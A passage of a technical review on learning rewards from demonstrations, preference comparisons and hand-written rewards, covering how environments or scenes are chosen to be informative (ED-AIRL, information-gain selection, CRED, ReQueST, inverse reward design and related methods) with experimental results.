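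ED-AIRL is designed for large or continuous worlds, where sampling from a belief is too slow. It builds on the AIRL algorithm from Fu and colleagues. It fits a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and treats these rewards as equally likely. It also fits one joint reward to all the demonstrations, with the same term g in every environment but a separate shaping term h for each. The expert next acts in the environment where a policy trained on the joint reward loses the most, as measured by the separate rewards.

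### Tests in mazes and on simulated robots

In the maze test, the learner saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes. ED-BIRL located all three goals and most of the lava, while the fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Domain randomisation, which placed an obstacle on each square with probability 0.3, also missed some of the goals.

Domain randomisation is common when training policies, because simulated runs are easy to produce and a few useless environments do no harm. A useless maze matters more when there are only three. On a second layout, three rounds of random mazes revealed only one goal, because the expert's best route always ended in the same corner. Even eight random mazes did not reveal all three goals, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had kept obstacles away from the start so that the expert couldn't be shut in.

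The control tests used a continuous maze and four simulated robots. For each task, Kleine Buening and colleagues made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls to the maze or changing the robots' bodies and gravity. Every method was given 50 expert trajectories. These came from five environments (ten for the maze) for ED-AIRL and random selection, and from the unmodified base environment for ordinary AIRL, the other reward-learning method. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward in each test environment. In the table of test scores below, 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy. The imitation column gives the best of three methods that copy behaviour without learning a reusable reward.

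| Task | ED-AIRL | Random selection | Base environment only | Best imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 75 |

The evidence for observing demonstrations in several environments is stronger than the evidence for choosing those environments carefully. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random selection did as well as ED-AIRL, and both scored well above the reward learned in the base environment. ED-AIRL beat random selection by 18 points in the continuous maze and by 16 on Swimmer, but with five to ten runs per method, those leads are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors.

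Plain imitation won easily on Swimmer. The copied policies did almost as well after changes in gravity or body shape, so a transferable reward could add little. A score of 130 also suggests that the experts trained for the altered environments were not very good. Imitation won on Ant too, where all three reward-learning methods did worse than random behaviour. AIRL is known to fail on standard Ant, and better demonstrations can't help if the algorithm doesn't extract a usable reward from them.

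The continuous maze shows most clearly what varying the environment adds. The agent has to collect several targets in any order, but in the base environment the expert always collected the right one first, then the middle, then the left. AIRL learned a reward that favoured this order and penalised the agent for collecting the left target when a wall blocked the right one. More trajectories from the same environment did not noticeably improve AIRL's score, whereas ED-AIRL improved until about 25 trajectories and learned a reward that did not favour any order.

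### Measuring what an environment would reveal

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) chooses environments by how much information they would provide about the reward. *AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile et al., 2024), an earlier workshop paper with the same general aim, proposed an algorithm that generates informative environments. Villin and colleagues describe that algorithm as maximising the entropy of behaviour. Their own paper adds a guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner needs.

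In Villin and colleagues' setting, the expert makes entropy-regularised choices over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. The reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ is a known vector of features and θ is the vector of their unknown weights. Let V_P(θ) be the best achievable return under dynamics P, including entropy. The information that P provides is H_P, the matrix of second derivatives of V_P, which describes its curvature.

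Curvature has a simple meaning when the environment involves no chance. Pick a direction v, which is some way of changing the reward, and add up how much the change contributes to each of the expert's runs. Then

curvature along v = η × the variance of that total across runs

If the change adds the same amount to every run, the expert has no reason to behave differently, so the variance is zero and the learner can't infer anything about v from demonstrations. If it adds more to some runs than to others, the expert's choices shift in a way the learner can detect.

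In the environment where L leads to A and R leads to B, with a reward of 1 at B, no discounting and η = 1, the expert chooses L 27% of the time. Raising the reward at A by 1 adds 1 to the return of those runs and 0 to the others, which gives a curvature of 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.20. Raising the reward for L by 1 and lowering the reward at A by 1 adds 0 to every run, so the curvature is zero. This change is the potential shaping that caused the problem earlier. In the version where L ends the episode at once, the same change adds 1 to every run that takes L, so the curvature is 0.20 and demonstrations give information about the change that they don't give in the first environment.

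To choose the next environment, the learner compares what each one offers with what it already has. If H is the sum of the curvature matrices from all rounds so far, the information gain of P is

g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v)

where v ranges over the directions that at least one available environment can inform. The learner picks the environment with the largest g. The main experiments use a variant that takes all directions into account instead of only the one with the highest ratio.

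Suppose the available set contains nine copies of the original L and R environment and one of the version where L ends the episode. A round-robin schedule, which visits each environment in turn, would use 90 of 100 demonstrations on the nine copies. With the information rule, a demonstration in any of the copies lowers the gain of all nine, so the learner soon alternates between the two versions and uses about 50 demonstrations in each.

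The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a round-robin warm-up and switch to the information rule once the estimate of the reward is good enough. The warm-up length their theory requires also depends on the true reward, so in their experiments they used a third of the budget for the warm-up.

### The error that shrinks and the error that stays

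After n rounds with m demonstrations in each, Villin and colleagues bound the regret in every available environment by roughly

d⋆ d_U / (n m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the set of environments can inform, and d⋆ is a related quantity that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. Only the product nm matters up to a limit on m, so a lab that finds it expensive to rebuild the environment can collect several demonstrations before each change.

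The number of available environments affects how long the warm-up lasts but not this rate. For a round-robin schedule, the same analysis replaces d_U with the number of environments, so adding redundant environments makes the guarantee worse.

For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that does not depend on n or m. It comes from reward directions that demonstrations in the available environments give no information about, such as the difference between valuing R and valuing B in the two versions of the L and R example. The term grows as behaviour in the new environment depends more on these directions and as the possible rewards get larger. A better selection rule can't reduce this term; that requires adding a different environment to the set.

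### Tests of the information rule

Villin and colleagues first used random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each set contained ten environments, the learner saw 100 demonstrations one at a time, and they repeated everything 20 times. They built four kinds of set, using the principal angles described earlier to control how much the environments differed:

- In *equivalent* sets, a reward learned in one environment transfers perfectly to the others. All the methods performed about equally well, including imitation.
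- In *similar* sets, rewards transfer well but not perfectly. Methods that saw only one environment began to stall, and the problem grew as the sets became more diverse.
- In *uniformly diverse* sets, all pairs of environments are meant to differ by about the same amount. The information rule visited them almost as evenly as round-robin.
- In *arbitrarily diverse* sets, some environments are close to many others and some are isolated. The information rule had its largest advantage here, and concentrated on environments from which rewards transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one.

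The rewards learned from the last two kinds were tested on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table shows the worst regret across these dynamics, multiplied by 100, with entropy included in the return.

| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Maximin Bayesian regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
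| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, nearly all the improvement came from seeing more than one environment, and how the learner chose them hardly mattered. Choosing by regret was slightly worse than taking turns. The choice mattered more in the arbitrarily diverse sets. There, taking turns barely reduced the regret compared with cloning the expert's behaviour in a single environment (19.59 against 20.01), while the information rule reduced it by about a third.

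The labels describe how evenly diversity is spread, but the two columns also differ in the amount of diversity. The search that built the uniformly diverse sets had a target of 45° for the second principal angle between environments, but the average was 0.03 radians, or about 2°. The average for the arbitrarily diverse sets was about 33°.

The second test used 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, ranging from almost empty to having every goal blocked. The agent earned reward by waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, the information rule needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that round-robin reached with 100. It also did better than round-robin and maximin regret on sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

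The bounds don't explain these results, because they are better for the information rule than for round-robin only when there are more environments than reward directions. Demonstrations in a single world with 20 states and 5 actions can provide information on roughly 80 directions, since the expert's policy contains four independent probabilities per state, but those sets had only ten environments. Demonstrations in an open 7 × 7 maze with five actions can provide information on nearly 200 directions, and there were only 100 mazes.

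The warm-up was also unnecessary in practice. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the final regret rose steadily with the share of the budget used for the warm-up. Compared with no warm-up, using a third of the budget raised regret by about 15%, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled it. In the 100 mazes, the version with a warm-up took about 60 trajectories to catch up with the version without one. Villin and colleagues suggest that the information rule may already begin with environments that inform new directions, which was the purpose of the warm-up. They have not proved that this always happens, so the guarantee covers only the slower version with the warm-up.

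Choosing the whole sequence of environments before seeing any demonstration was competitive in the random worlds but did worse than round-robin in the mazes. In the mazes, knowing roughly where the rewards are seems to help in deciding which walls are useful.

### Unsolvable mazes

The two papers differ on mazes where the expert can't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues say these mazes "yield no information at all" and therefore count them against domain randomisation. Villin and colleagues, however, found that their rule often selected such mazes. Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis co-wrote both papers.

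Villin and colleagues explain that an entropy-regularised expert wanders at random if the goals are blocked but the rest of the maze is open. The expert would head for any reachable square that carried a reward, so random wandering is evidence that all of these squares are worth the same. In a maze with 49 squares and three goals, this determines a large part of the reward, so a later demonstration only has to locate the goals among the remaining squares.

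This reasoning also seems to apply to the earlier paper. Kleine Buening and colleagues modelled an expert who picks at random among equally good actions. If no goal were reachable, this expert would wander but still avoid any lava. Their claim holds in a narrower case, where the expert would behave the same way under every possible reward. One of their continuous mazes was designed this way, with an agent that could not move, and ED-AIRL consistently avoided that maze.

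The regret rule is less likely to select unsolvable mazes because it favors environments where a mistake would lose a lot of return. If the learner already believes that nothing valuable is within reach, no policy can lose much there. The two papers also score policies differently. About a third of the 100 mazes were unsolvable, and Villin and colleagues include entropy in the return, so a policy that pursues an imaginary reward in one of these mazes loses points. Under the plain return used in the earlier paper, it would lose nothing as long as it avoided lava.

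When the experts are human, Kleine Buening and colleagues' advice may still be better in practice. A person who sees that every goal is blocked might well stop and wait, and an algorithm that models blocked experts as wandering randomly would treat this as evidence that the person likes the square where they stopped.

### Assumptions and costs

All the experts in these experiments were computed policies, not people. For the information rule, the learner must also know η, which sets how random the expert's choices are. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong value of η makes the learner recover the wrong reward. If an expert is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, its choices look exactly like those of an expert whose rewards are all twice as large, so the learner recovers the doubled reward. The regret this causes grows with the square of the relative error in η, and more demonstrations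 don't remove it. The theory doesn't cover an expert who never makes mistakes, because the curvature calculation requires some randomness in the expert's choices.

The worlds are also small. ED-BIRL's largest test had 50 states, and the information rule has been tested on nothing larger than the 49-square mazes. Linear rewards can express any preference in worlds of this size, because φ can have a separate entry for every state and action. In a larger world, someone has to choose the features, and any preference the features don't capture will be missing from the learned reward, however well the learner chooses environments. Villin and colleagues propose taking the features from the last layer of a neural network but have not tested this.

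Computing time is another obstacle, particularly for the regret rule, which compares environments by computing the best policy for every combination of environment and candidate reward. With 100 environments, that is on the order of 5,000 policies in round 50 alone. ED-AIRL took between half a day and a full day on one machine to run five rounds on a simulated robot, even though it considered only five randomly drawn candidates at each step. The information rule takes less computation because it reuses the policies from fitting the reward, but it still needs one policy for each available environment.

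Both methods also need an expert who can perform the task in whatever environment the algorithm selects, including ones with unfamiliar gravity or an altered body. If nobody can do that, people may still be able to compare clips of an agent attempting the task.

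## Designing scenes for preference comparisons

A reward model can learn from a comparison only about the ways the two clips differ, and the scene (the layout, objects and surfaces around the robot) limits how much they can differ.

Like Villin and colleagues, most researchers who study how to choose comparisons assume a linear reward, but its features describe the whole trajectory:

R(τ) = w · Φ(τ)

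Φ(τ) lists the features, such as path length and distance on grass, and w holds the weight that the person gives to each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)), with ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that ψ captures everything the question can reveal about w. If both trajectories cover the same distance on grass, the grass entry of ψ is zero and the weight for grass drops out of the formula.

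Suppose a delivery robot can take a 300-metre route or a 500-metre route to a customer. The robot loses 1 point for every 100 metres it travels. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses about whether the person minds it crossing grass: grass carries no extra penalty, or the robot loses another 4 points for every 100 metres of it.

| Scene | Chance of preferring the short route if grass costs nothing extra | Chance if grass costs 4 extra | Expected information |
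|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes paved | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| 100 m of the short route is grass | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 100 m of each route is grass | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |

The robot can't learn anything about grass when both routes are paved, no matter how many times it asks. If part of the short route is grass, a single answer in favour of that route raises the probability that grass carries no extra penalty from 50% to 88%.

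### Scoring a question by information gain

The last column of the table is the information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about w after hearing the answer I:

F = H(w) − E[H(w | I)]

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities. The same quantity can also be written as

F = H(I) − E[H(I | w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew w, because people answer inconsistently when two options are close. In the scene with grass on the short route, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's inconsistency accounts for 0.53 bits of it, which leaves 0.47 bits. When both routes are paved, all the uncertainty comes from inconsistency.

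*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses information gain in place of volume removal, a popular rule that favours questions whose answers seem to eliminate many candidate weights. The paper proves that comparing two identical trajectories gets the best possible score under volume removal. Each answer has a probability of one half whatever w is, so either answer halves the score of every candidate. Volume removal counts this as removing half of the total probability, even though the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same. In the paper's example, the rule selects a question about whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Under information gain, identical trajectories score zero. In a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three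 tasks.

### Searching over scenes as well as trajectories

CRED, short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, uses information gain to choose the scene too. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, adapted the idea from Kleine Buening and colleagues' work on demonstrations. Their objective is

max over z of max over (A, B) in Ξ(z) of F(A, B; z)

where z is the settings of the scene and Ξ(z) is the set of trajectory pairs that are possible in it. Each question takes six steps:

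1. Propose a scene.
2. Sample many weight vectors from the current belief and keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. Compute the best trajectory in the scene for each of these vectors.
4. Score every pair of these trajectories by information gain and keep the best pair.
5. Repeat for other scenes, then show the person the best pair found in any of them.
6. Update the belief with the answer.

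When both routes in the delivery example are paved, the short route is best under both hypotheses, so step 3 produces the same trajectory twice. If the short route has grass on it, the long route is best under the hypothesis that grass lowers the reward, and the robot has a useful pair of trajectories to show.

Scoring a scene takes a lot of computation because it requires several rounds of planning or policy training. CRED therefore searches with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For an untried scene, the model gives an estimated score μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z). CRED next tries the scene with the highest μ(z) + κσ(z), where a larger κ gives more weight to unfamiliar scenes.

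### Tests with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested CRED on three tasks, each with ten simulated users who had different reward weights. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values.

| Task | Features in the reward | What CRED can change | Final correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) | Vertical speed, horizontal position | Wind power | 0.998 |
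| Carrying coffee across a table | Objects passed over, path length | Positions of the objects | 0.979 |
| Delivering food through streets | Path length, types of terrain | Surfaces along the shortest route | 0.906 |

The correlation passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the lander and 10 for the coffee task, while the delivery task needed about 16 questions to converge. A baseline modelled on the method of Christiano and colleagues stalled at around 0.6. It trained a policy on the average of the current belief, added some random actions, and stayed in one scene. After about eight questions, it stopped finding informative questions.

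Removing either the scene search or the sampled hypotheses made learning slower or less accurate on all three tasks. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) had measured the effect of such removals more directly, using an earlier version of the method. They learned a reward in one grid of mixed terrain, trained policies on that reward in three other grids, and scored those policies under the true reward. With the full method, the policies lost 0.7% of the achievable return on average. With only the sampled hypotheses they lost 4.5%, and with only the scene search 4.8%, no better than the 4.4% from random trajectories in the original grid. In this test, a better scene helped only when the method also generated trajectories that used it.

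Random scenes were a stronger baseline. Tung, Kumar and colleagues gave each random method as many scenes as the Bayesian optimisation had tried. CRED did better than all of them, except that random trajectories in random scenes were competitive in the delivery task. These trajectories did not have to reach the customer, so they could combine terrains in ways that no sensible delivery route would. A simulated user can still compare two such trajectories because it has direct access to the features.

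### The study with people

Tung, Kumar and colleagues then recruited 25 people, who each answered six questions for both the coffee task and the delivery task. The participants compared paths drawn as arrows over the scene. Everyone used CRED, the average-belief baseline, and random trajectories in random scenes. The table gives medians. Ease is on a scale from 1 to 7, and a lower workload is better.

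| | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Average-belief baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's lead in reward accuracy was statistically significant except against the random method on the coffee task. Both methods had a few outliers there, possibly from participants who ignored the instructions. On the delivery task, the random method that had competed well in tests with simulated users did clearly worse with real users.

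The random method also used worse trajectories, so the study doesn't isolate the value of choosing scenes. It also didn't measure the participants' own preferences. The researchers told everyone to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that grass might use more energy. They then compared the learned reward with fixed weights, such as −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. A participant could follow the instructions and still weigh grass against distance differently, so a correlation below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that learning failed.

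### Judging danger without entering it

CRED requires a simulator that the designer can rearrange. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had earlier worked on the case where no simulator exists and the agent shouldn't have to drive off a cliff for people to label the fall as bad. In their method, ReQueST, a neural network learns the dynamics from recorded runs, and an optimiser uses it to invent trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, although comparisons could be used instead. Each invented trajectory maximises

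J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how probable the trajectory is under the learned dynamics and λ sets how realistic it must be. J takes four forms in turn:

- disagreement among several reward models, to find steps whose labels are uncertain
- high predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours
- low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states
- distance from the trajectories that already have labels

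One test was a navigation task with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the corner far from the trap, so the labels on its real runs didn't cover the trap. Agents trained on those labels never completed the task when they started in the opposite corner, and they fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The high-reward trajectories also showed, before deployment, that the reward model had wrongly extrapolated from a few early demonstrations that continuing past the goal was good. New labels corrected this error.

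All the users in these experiments were programs with access to the true reward. The dynamics model also learned from random actions, which could be dangerous in the real world.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both with people. Contractors who had been told to avoid the edge explored a 3D arena for 160 hours, and the dynamics model learned from their runs. Contractors then watched videos generated by the model and drew curves rating each moment, for 10 hours in total. The resulting agent ate two of three apples on average. Training caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. An ordinary agent trained on the true reward ate all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

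When Rahtz and colleagues used good, unsafe and neutral labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos in the first round showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST keeps people waiting while an optimiser prepares each round of questions. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, including off the road, then compares pairs of clips from those drives and gives a reason for each preference. One setting they suggest treats an ordinary preference as a 75% chance of choosing that clip, and a preference given because the other clip is unsafe as a 100% chance. In tests with real users, collecting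 the drives in one go cut computing time, and using the safety reasons could make the deployed car safer, sometimes with worse performance.

### Limits of designed scenes

CRED's linear reward has the same weakness as Villin and colleagues' reward, because someone has to choose the features. If a person picks the longer route because the shorter one passes a school, and the reward has no feature for schools, the algorithm will attribute the choice to the surface or some other listed feature. Information gain doesn't reveal the missing feature, because it measures uncertainty only about the weights of the listed features. ReQueST avoids a hand-made list by training neural networks on the states, but such networks can also pick up misleading cues from the data.

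Some informative scenes are hard to judge. *DAPPER* (2025) tested real people and found that they could not tell apart about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours. When they did express a preference, it was correct more than 80% of the time, rising to 100% for sufficiently different pairs. Information gain is already low for pairs with nearly equal rewards. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the total difference in reward. If that difference is the same, the formula treats two routes that differ in length and four surfaces as no harder to compare than two that differ in one surface. Bıyık and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty that is smaller when one feature differs much more than the rest. They tested this penalty with simulated users, so it is not yet known whether it makes questions easier for people.

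Imagined scenes may also be impossible. A designer can put grass on a city street to tell two hypotheses apart, but the person's answer is useful only if they feel the same about grass in the places where it really occurs. Someone might accept a shortcut across a park and object to one across a neighbour's lawn. Tung, Hayes and Roncone explicitly assume that the true reward carries over between scenes.

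How realistic the trajectories should be depends on the task. Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task to need unrealistic trajectories, and ReQueST worked there only when λ, the weight on realism, was zero, which let the optimiser place the agent directly in the trap. In a car-racing game, the best results came from trajectories that obeyed the learned dynamics at every step. Reddy and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images are hard for users to interpret, and that such images matter less when training and deployment look alike.

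A trajectory that is possible in a learned simulator may be impossible in the real world. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which trains robot policies partly inside such simulators, omits a reward model from one of them because that simulator is too inaccurate for optimising a policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator is most likely to fail in the states that a changed policy reaches. It describes one system that retrains the simulator on new runs from the updated policy to counter this. For a hazardous task, that would mean collecting some of the real experience that the simulator was supposed to replace.

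## Reading a hand-written reward in the light of its training environment

Engineers often write the reward themselves instead of using demonstrations or comparisons. They try it in a few environments, watch what the robot does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the finished reward is only evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environments the designer had in mind.

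In one example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward contains no penalty for lava. If lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive into it.

### How probable a written reward is

Suppose that the true reward has weights w on a trajectory's features, as in CRED, and that Alice writes down weights v. Let Φ(v) be the average feature totals when the robot optimises v in the training environment. Then

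P(v | w) = exp(β w · Φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · Φ(u)), with the sum running over every reward u that Alice could have written

The term w · Φ(v) is the return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that v produces in training. Alice is therefore likely to write a reward if optimising it in the training environment produces behaviour that scores well under the true reward. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards.

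Say the training map offers a four-step dirt route and a two-step route across grass, and each step costs 1. Alice can write one of two rewards, which send the robot along the dirt or across the grass. With β = 1, the probability that she writes the dirt reward depends on the true penalties as follows:

| True penalty per grass square | True penalty per lava square | Return of dirt route | Return of grass route | Chance of writing the dirt reward |
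|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 88% |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | −6 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 10 | −4 | −2 | 12% |

If all four rows were equally likely beforehand, Alice's choice of the dirt reward raises the probability of a grass penalty from 50% to 88%. The probability of a lava penalty stays at 50%, because no route in training touches lava. More generally, her choice doesn't change the belief about lava as long as the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others.

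In this example Z has two terms, but real weights can take infinitely many values, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. The algorithm can't ignore Z, because Z differs between candidate true rewards. Without it, a candidate that gave high returns to every behaviour would look probable whatever Alice wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations, one that sums over a random sample of written rewards and one that sums over trajectories. The second turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The algorithm optimises Alice's reward in the training environment and treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations. Under this approximation, a written reward leaves much the same ambiguity as demonstrations in a single environment.

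### Planning with an uncertain reward

Suppose the robot now faces a map where the direct route crosses one lava square and a detour takes six more steps. It gives equal probability to a lava penalty of 10 and no penalty. The returns, leaving out the steps common to both routes, are:

| Route | If lava costs nothing | If lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
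| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A planner that maximises the average return uses only the mean reward, so it ignores the uncertainty and crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample rewards from the belief and choose the trajectory with the best worst case, which is the detour here.

A worst-case planner with the same rewards and the same belief can choose different routes depending on which route it scores as zero. If it scores both routes relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 and the straight route has a worst case of −4, so the robot takes the detour. If it scores them relative to the straight route, the straight route scores 0 and the detour has a worst case of −6, so the robot crosses the lava.

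Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points, and the average features of the training behaviour worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of their training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a test route like those it took in training. They also had the planner take the worst case separately at each step. This was more robust than taking it over a whole trajectory, probably because no single sampled reward then has to be the worst case for every type of terrain.

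"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid world with targets, grass, dirt and lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and the paper measured how often the robot entered lava. With a feature for each terrain, inverse reward design combined with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava, while literal optimisation of the written reward did not.

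A second version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than the literal one and headed for squares that both sensors read as targets. No real designer took part in any of these tests. Cues that agree in training but diverge later can also mislead a trained policy, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

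### Writing a reward for each environment

A designer who has to find one reward for many environments may fix the behaviour in one and break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combine them by multiplying the likelihoods:

P(w | v₁, …, vₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(vₙ | w, Mₙ)

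where vᵢ is the reward written for environment Mᵢ. Averaging the written weights would not work as well. If an environment contains no gravel, the designer can leave the gravel weight at any value, and an average would count that arbitrary number. The product ignores it because it has no effect on behaviour there.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on five grid maps and with 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a trajectory they had been shown. Averaged over both studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than designing a joint reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Treating the joint reward as evidence, as in inverse reward design, reduced its regret on the grid maps, but separate rewards still did better.

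In further grid tests, the advantage of dividing the work was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, the designer had to set every weight each time. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though regret was lower in all four cases.

People took longer on maps where few rewards produced the desired trajectory, but these maps led to lower regret because fewer other rewards would also have worked. However, all participants knew the right trajectory in advance, whereas a real designer has to decide what the robot should do.

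### Choosing between rewards

A final reward is evidence mostly about which behaviour was best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. Alice adjusts the agent's reward until it picks her favourite flight, a $7 nonstop. She dislikes overnight flights, but the agent never wrongly picks one while she is adjusting the reward, so she forgets to penalise them. The agent later books her an overnight flight.

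Their method asks Alice to choose from a small set of rewards instead. In the example, one reward would make the agent book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but choosing the second shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more to her than the $2 saving. A perfectly rational designer picking the best of four rewards can give only four answers, while a series of pairwise choices can distinguish all 24 rankings. The algorithm selects each question by information gain.

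The tests used simulated designers, who answered up to 20 questions about one training environment. The tasks were choosing among 100 flights with 20 features and navigating a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Mindermann and colleagues then used the average inferred reward to plan in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small sets gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and choosing the sets by information gain lowered regret further.

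In another version, the designer set the weight of a single feature while the algorithm fixed the rest. Answers about these linear rewards were enough to infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. When the algorithm wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident in a reward that performed badly in new environments.

### Proposing the next environment

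Better questions can't reveal preferences about something that never occurs in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing environments as a remedy. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed such a method. It plays a similar role to the environment-selection algorithms for demonstrations, but the person responds by revising a reward:

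1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current environments.
2. The algorithm updates its belief about the true reward.
3. It samples candidate environments and estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce its uncertainty in each.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Each proposal compared 64 environments under 500 sampled rewards, which required up to 32,000 driving plans and took four minutes.

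With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest obstacles. These crowded scenes tended to repeat difficulties that earlier rewards already handled. One informative environment the method proposed was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. The current reward is likely to be wrong in environments where plausible rewards disagree, which is probably why the algorithm found such failures without searching for them directly.

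He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no known true reward, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The rewards designed with informative environments caused the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. Some of the proposals that experts rated most clearly as edge cases involved a near miss but no violation, so a search based on violation counts would have overlooked them.

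### When caution blocks useful action

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a cautious robot would avoid an unexpected "giant pot of gold" as well as lava. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to worst-case planning more generally. A car should slow down for an unfamiliar object, but a robot vacuum cleaner that refuses to cross a new floor pattern is useless. They let the user set the balance with a number λ between 0 and 1:

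score = λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return over the worst cases

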